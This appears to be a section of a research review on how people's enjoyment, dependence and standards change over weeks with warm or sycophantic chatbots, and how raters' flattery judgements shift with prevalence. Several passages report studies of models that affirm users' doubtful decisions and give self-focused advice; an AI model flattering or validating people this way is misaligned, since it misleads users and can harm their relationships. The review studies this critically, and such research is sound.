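Kirk and colleagues draw on the idea from addiction research that liking and wanting usually go together, but that people can come to want a thing more while enjoying it less. To look for this pattern, they measured how sad people felt when conversations ended, whether people chose to say goodbye to the model, and whether they expected to seek AI companionship in future.

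Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions of the model, and faster for warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The increase could reflect a growing attachment that showed only when the loss was near, or the mild regret people feel when most things end.

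At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time without earning them more. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation trial. Goodbyes are valuable evidence because they are behaviour rather than ratings, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two trials. On average, warm models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest model also got many. The researchers suggest that people were curious how such a formal system would respond. Among those who said goodbye to it, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

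The wish for future companionship is better evidence that warmth itself had an effect. Before and after the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI. After adjusting for their earlier answers, those who had used a warm model scored about six points higher than those who had used a cold one. In the single-conversation trial, the difference a month later was under one point and could easily have been due to chance.

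In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations had turned personal. The study shows that people's desire to talk to an AI can grow with use, but it doesn't show that a friendlier manner causes this, because it didn't vary the model's warmth.

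Shi and colleagues also found that a single conversation can change whether people say they want to talk to an AI or a person. In two experiments, participants spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose an AI for next time, against 46% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. However, participants made the second choice straight after the conversation, and Kirk and colleagues' null result after a month suggests that the effect of one conversation may not last.

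Liking and wanting can also be compared within individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's enjoyment and separation distress were rising or falling:

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment rose | 45% | 13% |
| Enjoyment fell | 23% | 19% |

The researchers say the 23% of people whose distress rose while their enjoyment fell show signals of dependency. That share is lower than chance would produce. Enjoyment fell for about 42% of people and distress rose for about 68%, so 29% would be in this group if the two trends were unrelated. In this sample, enjoyment and distress mostly moved together. The table also shows only the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in enjoyment counts the same as a large one.

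The comparison between versions is more informative than the 23% alone. Warm models put about one more person in every 20 into the dependency group than cold models did. The difference was one in 12 between warm models discussing personal matters and cold models discussing policy.

It isn't necessarily unhealthy for attachment to grow as excitement fades, since this happens in many good marriages. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that a maturing relationship should also bring a growing sense of being understood. In the trial that sense declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warm models. Warm models also didn't measurably improve emotional or social health. This is a fair answer to the comparison with marriage, but it doesn't settle how serious the attachment was, since feeling sad when a daily chat ends is much milder than being unable to stop.

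### Whether first impressions overstate approval

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The lead after one conversation was misleadingly large, at 11 points, nearly three times its value at the end.

However, warm models were still ahead on engagement after 20 conversations, so a developer choosing on that measure would have made the same choice on either day. If both trends continued in a straight line, the cold models would catch up after about 12 more sessions. But habituation usually levels off, and if it did here, the warm models might keep a small lead indefinitely.

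Developers also tend to train models on choices between two replies, whereas participants in the trial scored the only version they had used. Someone who has talked to a cold model for a month may have grown to like it and still pick the warm reply when shown both. Asking participants to choose between warm and cold replies in the first and last weeks would test the claim about training more directly.

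Drop-out can't plausibly account for the result of this month-long study. About 89% of participants finished, and those in the main analysis gave an average of 19 of the 20 possible ratings. For drop-out alone to lower the warm group's average by 3.2 points, the 11% who left would need to have rated their model about 29 points higher than those who stayed, assuming the same share left each group. People who leave are more likely to have been bored, so their absence would hide a decline rather than create one. The researchers also reweighted their data, a standard correction when some kinds of people are missing, and got similar results.

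The change could also come from people drifting towards the middle of the scale. After enough ratings, they may stop bothering with high and low scores, which would lower the warm models' scores and raise the cold models' even if nobody's feelings had changed. The researchers cite stable helpfulness ratings as evidence that the effect was specific to enjoyment. Those ratings don't rule out drift, because warm and cold models were equally helpful to begin with, so there was no gap for it to close.

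Other measures better test whether participants slid towards the middle of the scales out of habit. If they had, the differences between groups should have shrunk, but two of them grew over the month. The difference in separation distress between warm and cold models increased. The difference in self-disclosure, meaning how comfortable people felt sharing personal information, between those who discussed personal matters and those who discussed policy rose from about 4 points to 9. These results don't fit a general drift to the middle, though people may answer some scales more lazily than others.

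The model's age is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading systems when the trial ran, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They accepted this because steering requires access to a model's internal workings, and because they wanted to control precisely how strongly they steered it. A more capable model might notice when a user wants sympathy and when they just want an answer. The steered model was pushed equally towards friendliness in every reply, and people probably tire fastest of friendliness that never varies. But users might become more attached to a better model, so the results for wanting could be underestimates.

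Findings about whether people tire of a chatbot may need repeating every few years as the technology changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. At the end, they did not see it as a friend. Most people in the 2025 trial also still thought of their model as a tool, but the warm versions moved them noticeably towards "friend".

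### Faded pleasure or a moved cut-off

Even if the decline for warm models is real, the ratings would look the same whether the warmth made less of an impression or people came to expect more of it. The rise for cold models is equally ambiguous, since people may have stopped minding the brusqueness or changed their idea of how a model should sound.

The trial can't show whether people tire of a warm model, because each participant rated only one version, the conversations were different every day, and there were no anchor items. Two of the other measures do offer hints.

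Participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation, without being asked to judge the model. Warm models improved mood more than cold ones, by about 2.9 points on average, but their benefit shrank by 0.12 points a session. For cold models the decline was 0.04 points a session and could have been due to chance. Stricter standards for how software should behave wouldn't obviously make a friendly chat less cheering, so this result favours habituation over a change in standards. It isn't conclusive, since people who expect more from a conversation may also come away disappointed.

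The ratings of the model as a friend or a tool complicate that account, because they settled by the end of the first week and then did not change. If people had stopped noticing the friendliness, the warm models should have begun to seem more like tools. Perhaps people still recognise a friendly manner long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure. If so, an evaluator who asks only "How warm was this reply?" could miss habituation.

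A better trial would end by showing all participants the same replies, written at all five levels of warmth, and asking how warm, pleasant and acceptable each one was. If those who had spent a month with a warm model found the replies as warm and as acceptable as everyone else did, but less pleasant, that would suggest habituation without a changed standard. If they agreed with the others about warmth and pleasantness but accepted fewer of the replies, their standard would probably have changed. Testing some participants again after a few weeks away from the model would show whether the pleasure came back.

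Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked some questions about acceptance, such as whether an AI may express emotions and whether relationships between people and AI are permissible. They used the answers, along with other attitudes, to divide participants into sceptics and enthusiasts. Asking the same questions every week would track acceptance more directly than ratings of how engaging a conversation was.

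*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) did measure acceptance before and after use. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that drew on their earlier conversations, some used one that had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one with no personal information. With all three versions, participants rated the chatbot as more useful and competent each day, and felt closer to it. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change.

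Yet they became more accepting of the general idea of confiding in a chatbot. Agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots rose by 0.47 points, to seek care from them by 0.45, and to share intimate information with an AI by 0.74. In the terms of the cut-off model, people seem to have become more lenient about the role a chatbot may play without changing their view of the replies they got.

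Five days of use may not have caused all of this. Every group talked to an AI, so we can't tell how answers would have changed without one. Some participants may also have felt awkward saying that people shouldn't confide in chatbots after doing so themselves. But after adjusting for earlier answers, participants whose chatbot remembered previous conversations ended up slightly less accepting of chatbots as a source of care than those whose chatbot had no personal information. This suggests people were responding partly to their experience, not only to being asked twice.

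Akbulut and colleagues' results don't contradict the four-week trial. Feeling close to a chatbot or finding it useful is different from finding it engaging, and five days may be too short for much habituation. The team had also changed the chatbot's instructions after a pilot so that it wouldn't make conversations more emotional. More importantly, someone may enjoy a chatbot's affection less each week while also objecting to it less. A developer who saw only the falling enjoyment would wrongly conclude that the person's standards had tightened.

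### Beyond four weeks

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions rated them, then spent four weeks with a new chatbot. In the second week, their ratings of the new chatbot moved significantly further from their ratings of their own companions on 16 of 22 measures. A straight line fitted to the whole month would obscure such a sudden change, so it may be wrong to treat the four weeks as a single trend. Four weeks is also a short time to study a habit, although it is long for an experiment.

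Accounts from long-term users suggest that there may be no typical path. Some of the people interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) started using a companion casually or for work and became more attached to it. Others came to use it less. One still felt bonded but now used it only occasionally, and compared it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Another had needed it for a particular period and stopped using it when that period ended. An average across such users could stay flat even if almost all of them were changing.

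Surveys of existing users are also limited because people who get bored tend to leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users and found that their engagement generally persisted. Those who had used their chatbot most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, but how much they had confided in it made no significant difference. Continued use doesn't rule out habituation, because people can keep up a routine that no longer gives them much pleasure. It is also weak evidence of how those who left would judge the same replies now. In the experiment, people were paid to keep talking to a model whether or not they enjoyed it, and Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary users would stay with a colder one long enough to grow fond of it.

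## Whether agreement and validation keep their appeal

People might tire of a model that always agrees with them, as they seem to tire a little of a friendly one. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues can't show whether they do, because its warm models also agreed with users more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides the best evidence on agreement alone, from five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States in early 2026. In the longest, people who talked to a model that affirmed their views for three weeks felt slightly more understood by it over time. The experiments concern AI personality directly but, like the warmth trial, they measured liking and wanting rather than acceptance.

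### What agreement gives people

The first two experiments suggest why agreement is appealing. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated emotional support (understanding and care) 0.77 standard deviations more important from a person than from an AI, and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) 0.64 more important. They rated practical advice about equally important from either. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic model scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support, but no higher for advice.

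People therefore seem to enjoy validation from AI even though they mainly look for it elsewhere. A developer who only asked users what they want from a model would underestimate how much validation appeals to them.

### Three weeks of agreement

In the longest experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 adults to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no AI. Participants who used a model had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The list focused on doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where a model that simply agreed could do some harm.

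All three versions had the same instructions on tone. But GPT-4o tends to agree with users even without being told to, so the researchers had it revise each neutral reply to remove any validating language. This makes the neutral version a cleaner comparison than an ordinary chatbot, though the editing may have removed some warmth along with the agreement.

After each conversation, participants rated how understood they felt, how helpful the conversation was, how good they felt, how certain they were of their views and whether they meant to act on the advice. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one on everything except certainty. Over the three weeks, ratings for feeling understood rose, while the others stayed flat or fell slightly.

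Participants in the neutral group also came to feel more understood, although they started lower and the increase was slower. The models kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they couldn't build up knowledge of a participant over time. Participants may have learned how to explain their problems to a chatbot, or got used to confiding in one. The increase in the neutral group is therefore probably due to familiarity, and only the extra increase in the sycophantic group can be attributed to agreement.

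Each week, participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assigned model and to close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. This difference between the groups appeared early and then persisted, although the paper's abstract makes the change sound gradual by describing users as becoming nearly as likely to turn to the sycophantic AI. The survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general rather than the assigned model, so there is no matching baseline for measuring change.

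In the last experiment, 500 other people had a three-turn conversation with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, and neither of the others got much more than a quarter. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

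The researchers conclude that letting users pick a style won't do much to curb sycophancy. That is fair for first choices, though the alternatives were unusually plain, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for extra sycophancy over an ordinary model. But the researchers' participants had talked to each version only briefly. Offering the same choice at the end of the three-week trial would have shown whether people who had used a sycophantic model for that long still wanted it.

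### Agreement compared with warmth

At first sight, agreement seems to last better than warmth.

| | Warm models, 20 conversations in four weeks | Sycophantic model, 12 conversations in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | Lead over cold models fell from 11 points to 4 | Not asked |
| Mood after talking | Benefit shrank | Flat or slightly down |
| Helpfulness | About the same as cold models, with no clear change | Flat or slightly down |
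| Feeling understood | Fell | Rose |
| Wanting more | Sadness when conversations ended rose | Stronger interest in its advice appeared early and held |

Much of the contrast comes from the questions. The appeal of warm models declined most clearly in ratings of how engaging they were, and the agreement researchers don't report asking about that. The two teams got similar answers to similar questions, except on feeling understood. Even there the questions differed, because Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the model and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts. Someone could easily think that a chatbot understood today's problem but feel less connected to it than two weeks earlier.

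The number of conversations matters too. Engagement with warm models fell by 0.17 points per conversation on a 100-point scale, which is less than two points between the first and twelfth conversations, or about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. If people had tired of agreement at the same rate, the researchers might well have described their ratings as flat or slightly declining, as they did. However, a shorter trial can't explain why people felt increasingly understood.

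The choice of personal topics can't explain the difference either. In the warmth trial, conversations about personal matters lost their appeal faster than conversations about policy, so a study made up entirely of personal conversations should have found more fading. People's sense of being understood also fell with both kinds of topic. Being able to pick from 16 topics may instead have kept that study's conversations fresh.

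That leaves the difference between agreement and friendliness. A friendly manner is much the same every day, but agreement always concerns something new, such as a decision to leave a job or a refusal to lend money, and people habituate less when the stimulus changes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The warm models also told jokes and claimed to have had personal experiences, which may have drawn attention away from the user and made people feel less understood. The two teams also used different models in different countries, and GPT-4o may have been better than Llama-3.1-70B at understanding what people meant.

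To separate these explanations, a trial would need to compare four versions of one model (friendly and agreeing, friendly and neutral, plain and agreeing, and plain and neutral) and ask participants the same questions after every conversation. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence suggests only that agreement kept most of its appeal for 12 conversations, and doesn't show whether that appeal lasts longer than the appeal of warmth.

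### Turning to AI with personal matters

People can also come to want more from AI even if their enjoyment of each conversation doesn't change. In a month-long study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. They also varied whether people typed or spoke. They asked participants whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could pick more than one.

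| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 people | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

After adjusting for what people chose at the start, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group moved away from humans significantly more than the non-personal group. Even in that group, far more people chose a human than a chatbot.

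The results call for caution because the groups differed before the study started. If the groups were the same size, random assignment would produce gaps like those between 31.6%, 24.9% and 20.2% less than one time in 100. The gaps probably arose because the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. They removed those who dropped out, missed too many days or wrote too little. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot would have been especially likely to be missing from the group that had to do it every day. Adjusting for starting preferences helps, but it can't show how the missing people would have changed.

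The design also didn't isolate the effect of agreement. Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose a chatbot afterwards, but so were those who shared more of their problems, and people who share more problems naturally receive more validation.

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that people often come across emotional support from AI by accident, for instance while asking for help with a tense email, find it better than they expected and return for more. They describe this as path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steer later ones. Their shorter experiments support the claim that people underestimate this support at first. After five minutes with a chatbot, people rated the emotional support it could give 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale. Those who had wanted to talk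 to a human now rated it about as highly as those who had wanted a chatbot had rated it before the conversation.

This looks like learning rather than a changed standard. Participants seem to have raised their estimate of what AI offers, and nothing in the study shows that they lowered what they required of it. The study didn't ask them whether a chatbot ought to play this role. The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues did ask, and participants' more accepting answers at the end remain closer to evidence of a changed standard for AI.

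People's messages to a model can also show whether they come to rely on it more. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, went back to 95,405 messages from the three-week agreement trial and counted requests for the model to supply a judgement, an interpretation, a decision or a script on a personal matter. These made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic model, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one, and the trends over time were almost identical in the three groups. If agreement became more appealing with time, the share of these requests should have risen more for the sycophantic model than for the others, and it should not have been just as high for the challenging model.

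The same team also analysed ChatGPT-style histories that 52 people had donated, and found that such requests had become more common among their personal questions. But more requests don't imply more approval. When the researchers showed participants how often they did this, 19 said they intended to do it less. Asked how an AI should handle personal questions, 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion and six towards being told what to do, while 24 wanted an equal balance. A developer who took the rising number of requests as a sign of what people find acceptable would have misread a good many of them. (Participants answered just after seeing their own figures, though, so some may have been embarrassed into it.)

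### A new chatbot and an old companion

Familiarity can make it look as if people's standards have settled. *How AI Companionship Develops* reports a four-week study that began with 110 users of the companion apps Replika or Character.AI. They were given a new chatbot, which they talked to and rated once a week. It was a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with only a brief instruction to listen and respond as a companion, and it could draw on their earlier chats. For three of the 22 measures, the table shows how far the new chatbot's ratings fell below those that participants had given their own companions at the start, on seven-point scales.

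| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The researchers conclude that from the third week, ratings of the new chatbot converged on those of participants' own companions on 16 of the 22 measures. But this convergence mostly reversed a drop in the chatbot's ratings in the second week. The two sets of ratings differed significantly on eight measures after the first conversation and on nine after the last. The researchers also extend their fitted curves to predict that most of the remaining gaps would close after two to four more conversations. This prediction follows largely from their choice of quadratic curves, because a quadratic curve that has turned back towards zero must eventually reach it.

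People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. They may have judged it at first by what they were used to, been disappointed in the second week and then adjusted to it. By the fourth week 26 people had left, and some of them may have been the most disappointed. Participants didn't rate their own companions again, so those ratings could have changed too. Getting used to the chatbot is enough to explain the recovery. None of this indicates that participants' standards changed, because they reported how the chatbot seemed to them and how attached they were, not whether it should behave as it did.

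People who get used to a chatbot don't necessarily want to keep using it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 65 people in the chatbot group answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended. Fourteen had used the chatbot again, and six were still using it. In the comparison group, which had played word games, 40 out of 65 had kept playing.

### Higher expectations of other people

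The strongest hint that a standard has moved concerns friends and family rather than AI. In the three-week agreement trial, people who used the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral model. Yet the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. In the cut-off model, a higher bar would look roughly like this, because people would be less satisfied with the same level of understanding from their friends.

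The researchers favour this explanation. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their model. In the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers could randomise which model people used, but not the gap. Someone who had fallen out with a friend that week might report both a small gap and low satisfaction, whatever their standards.

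An earlier experiment in the series gives the idea some support. After one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral model, 592 people imagined discussing the same problem with a particular friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Because the experiment measured expectations, it doesn't show that people would have judged the conversation more harshly after having it.

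The difference in satisfaction is also small, and the researchers had classed it in advance as exploratory. They tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic model lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Participants' social lives may also have actually got worse. The sycophantic model's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and participants were more inclined to act on it. Someone whose model had supported their refusal to help a friend might well have had a less pleasant week. The researchers also tested whether agreement makes people blame the other person in a conflict, and found no such effect in a separate study of 1,099 people. But that study involved a single conversation, so bad advice had little time to do harm.

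AI can affect people's social lives without changing their standards. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. Using AI for such tasks removes some reasons to talk to other people, but that can't easily account for the lower satisfaction in the agreement trial, where the time people spent with others hardly differed between the groups.

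A direct test would use recorded human behaviour as anchor items. Participants could watch the same conversations between friends before and after several weeks of using a sycophantic or neutral model, then rate how understanding the listener was and say whether that was good enough. If their scores for understanding stayed the same but they more often said it wasn't good enough, their standard for people would have risen.

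## Whether recent examples move the cut-off

A reply that sounds effusive after a run of curt ones may sound ordinary after a run of gushing ones. In this process, called recalibration, recent examples move a rater's cut-off. Unlike habituation, recalibration can change how many replies a rater calls "flattering" without changing how those replies feel. Psychologists have produced such shifts in a single session with coloured dots, faces and research proposals. The effect with AI replies is harder to predict, because when something becomes rare, people sometimes start seeing it where they didn't before and sometimes stop noticing it.

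### Seeing more of what has become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue, without being told if they were right. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for some students but fell to 6% for the rest after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students showed no such change, so boredom and practice can't explain it.

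Six more experiments varied the procedure or the subject:

| Judgement | People | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dot blue? | 39 | Blue became rare, and participants knew it would | More in-between dots called blue |
| Is the dot blue? | 91 | Blue became rare, and some participants had instructions or pay to stay consistent | More in-between dots called blue |
| Is the dot blue? | 37 | Blue became rare, suddenly for some and gradually for others | More in-between dots called blue |
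| Is the dot blue? | 22 | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer in-between dots called blue |
| Is the person a threat? | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More neutral faces called threats |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

In the researchers' statistical model, the shift was larger among students who were asked to be consistent but offered no money than among those who weren't asked. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the shift by about 30%.

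The last experiment most resembles judging an AI's manner, because participants read short texts, had no correct answer to look up and decided what ought to be allowed. Acting as an ethics board, they approved or rejected proposals that other people had already rated from 1 to 7. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a natural remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants grew less willing to approve ambiguous ones. However, all the participants were Harvard students, and the researchers didn't test them again later to see whether the change lasted.

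A common explanation for the shift is that people judge a case partly by its rank among recent cases. When very blue dots are rare, a middling dot is among the bluest around. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study by Levari that supports this. The shift shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to cover a wider range, which kept in-between cases in the same relative position. But Albrecht and Spektor also cite experiments in which the shift appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical account wouldn't predict. If beliefs about gender affect the shift, beliefs about how software should behave might too.

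### Missing what has become rare

Baggage screeners and radiologists tend to make the opposite mistake. They miss weapons and tumours more often when these are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The average may be too high, because small studies found larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data, but the direction of the effect is much less doubtful.

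In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the same people made opposite mistakes with and without feedback. Each of the 51 people analysed judged two sets of 600 dots, once with feedback after every answer and once without. In both sets, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. With feedback, people became less likely to call dots of the same colour blue once blue was rare, and even rejected some of the bluest. Without feedback, they became more likely to call them blue. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback set first stayed strict in the set without feedback.

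Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct themselves with or without feedback, but have different information in each case. Without feedback, they can only track their own answers. Someone who has been saying "blue" about half the time and then says "not blue" nine times in ten may suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. With feedback, people see their errors. When few dots are blue, most errors are false alarms because there are few blue dots to miss, so people say "blue" less often.

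Removing feedback doesn't always widen a category, though. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal white blood cells while the share of such cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became stricter about what they called abnormal when they got feedback, and neither changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports similar results for images of skin lesions, though the category widened slightly without feedback, which could have been due to chance. After seeing rare targets with feedback, people were also stricter in the next set of images, so a rater's cut-off may depend on an earlier job as well as the current one.

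Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from the wider literature that widening occurs most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear definition. People who have a reliable figure for how rare targets are tend to become stricter, even without feedback. The dots experiment doesn't contradict this, because the students were warned that blue dots would become less common but not told by how much.

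### Two movements of one cut-off

Both effects fit the cut-off model. Suppose a rater calls a reply flattering when its perceived flattery, plus random error, reaches the cut-off, and rejects every reply they call flattering. Suppose also that an ordinary, kind reply has a perceived flattery of 4, a grossly flattering one has 6, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Cut-off | Gross flattery called flattering | Kindness called flattering |
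|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 84% | 16% |
| Widened concept | 4.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Low-prevalence effect | 5.5 | 69% | 7% |

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, summarises each row with two numbers. If H is the share of gross flattery that the rater catches and F is the share of kind replies that the rater wrongly calls flattering, then

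sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Sensitivity is 2 in every row, so the rater can always tell kindness from flattery equally well. The criterion moves from 0 to −0.5 when the concept widens and to 0.5 under the low-prevalence effect. An evaluator who counted only the flattery that raters caught would think the widened concept was an improvement.

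A changed criterion doesn't prove that the rater's standard has moved, since the same replies may now seem more flattering to them. This may be part of what happens with colours. According to *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing the mix of colours also changed how similar people found them, even when they weren't asked to categorise them. Something similar could happen with praise. A person who goes a month without an extravagant compliment may become less used to flattery and find a mild compliment more flattering.

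### Rare targets on a labelling platform

Labelling companies often mix in items with known answers to check raters and give them feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether the choice of these items changes how people label the rest. On a medical labelling app, 290 people competed for small prizes by looking for blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of those showed blast cells. Among the images with feedback, the share was 20% for some people and 50% for others.

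When blast cells were rare in the feedback images, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells in the images without feedback and mistook 10–15% of the normal cells for blast cells. When half the feedback images showed blast cells, misses fell, false alarms rose, and the two error rates became much more even. Changing the feedback images had moved people's cut-offs, although the images without feedback stayed the same. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of feedback from that of exposure, because the balanced feedback also raised the overall share of blast cells people saw from 20% to 30%.

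Combining several people's answers reduces noise, but it helps less when everyone errs in the same direction. When blast cells were rare in the feedback, the pooled yes-or-no answers of groups of nine still missed 28% of them. Image classifiers trained on the pooled yes-or-no answers reproduced much of the bias and missed 24%. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, participants knew that only 10% of the cells were blast cells and missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven people missed even more, because majority voting amplifies errors that most people make.

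The researchers found a good correction, which was to ask for probabilities instead of yes or no, adjust each person's answers using the items with known answers, and then adjust the group's average in the same way. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. This method would be hard to apply to AI personality. Three pathologists can settle what a cell is, but even experienced teachers disagree about which praise is excessive, so a company that gave raters feedback on flattery would be teaching them its own standard.

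### If developers removed most gross flattery

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 replies, half of them grossly flattering and half merely kind, and calls 50% of them flattering. The developer then retrains the model, and in the next 1,000 replies only 60 are grossly flattering. Using the cut-offs from the earlier example, the rater would now give these verdicts:

| Cut-off after retraining | Gross flattery flagged, out of 60 | Kind replies flagged, out of 940 | Share of all replies flagged |
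|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (5) | 50 | 149 | 20% |
| Widened concept (4.5) | 56 | 290 | 35% |
| Low-prevalence effect (5.5) | 41 | 63 | 10% |

Even if the cut-off does not move, three-quarters of the replies the rater flags are now kind ones. A developer who read them might conclude that people had turned against kindness, when the rater was only making the same mistakes as before on a different mix of replies.

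If the concept widens, the rater calls ordinary kindness flattery nearly twice as often as before, so the share of flagged replies falls by only 30% even though gross flattery has fallen by 88%. A developer who trusted the 30% figure might remove more warmth, and even milder replies would then begin to stand out. Under the low-prevalence effect, the rater misses 19 of the 60 grossly flattering replies instead of 10, and the developer is likely to declare the problem solved too early.

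Which of these is more likely depends on the task. Widening is more likely when raters, like ordinary users, get no feedback, work from a loose definition and don't know how common flattery is. Raters who regularly learn whether they gave the "correct" verdict would be more likely to start missing flattery. Under the ranking explanation, kindness should be less likely to be mistaken for flattery if the flattery that remains is more extreme than before. Pairwise choices might show neither effect, because they don't record where raters place the cut-off.

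Nobody appears to have tested any of this on AI replies. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a related limitation of its own method: introducing an automated classifier can change the mix of items people see, and therefore how they label borderline ones. It doesn't test whether this happens.

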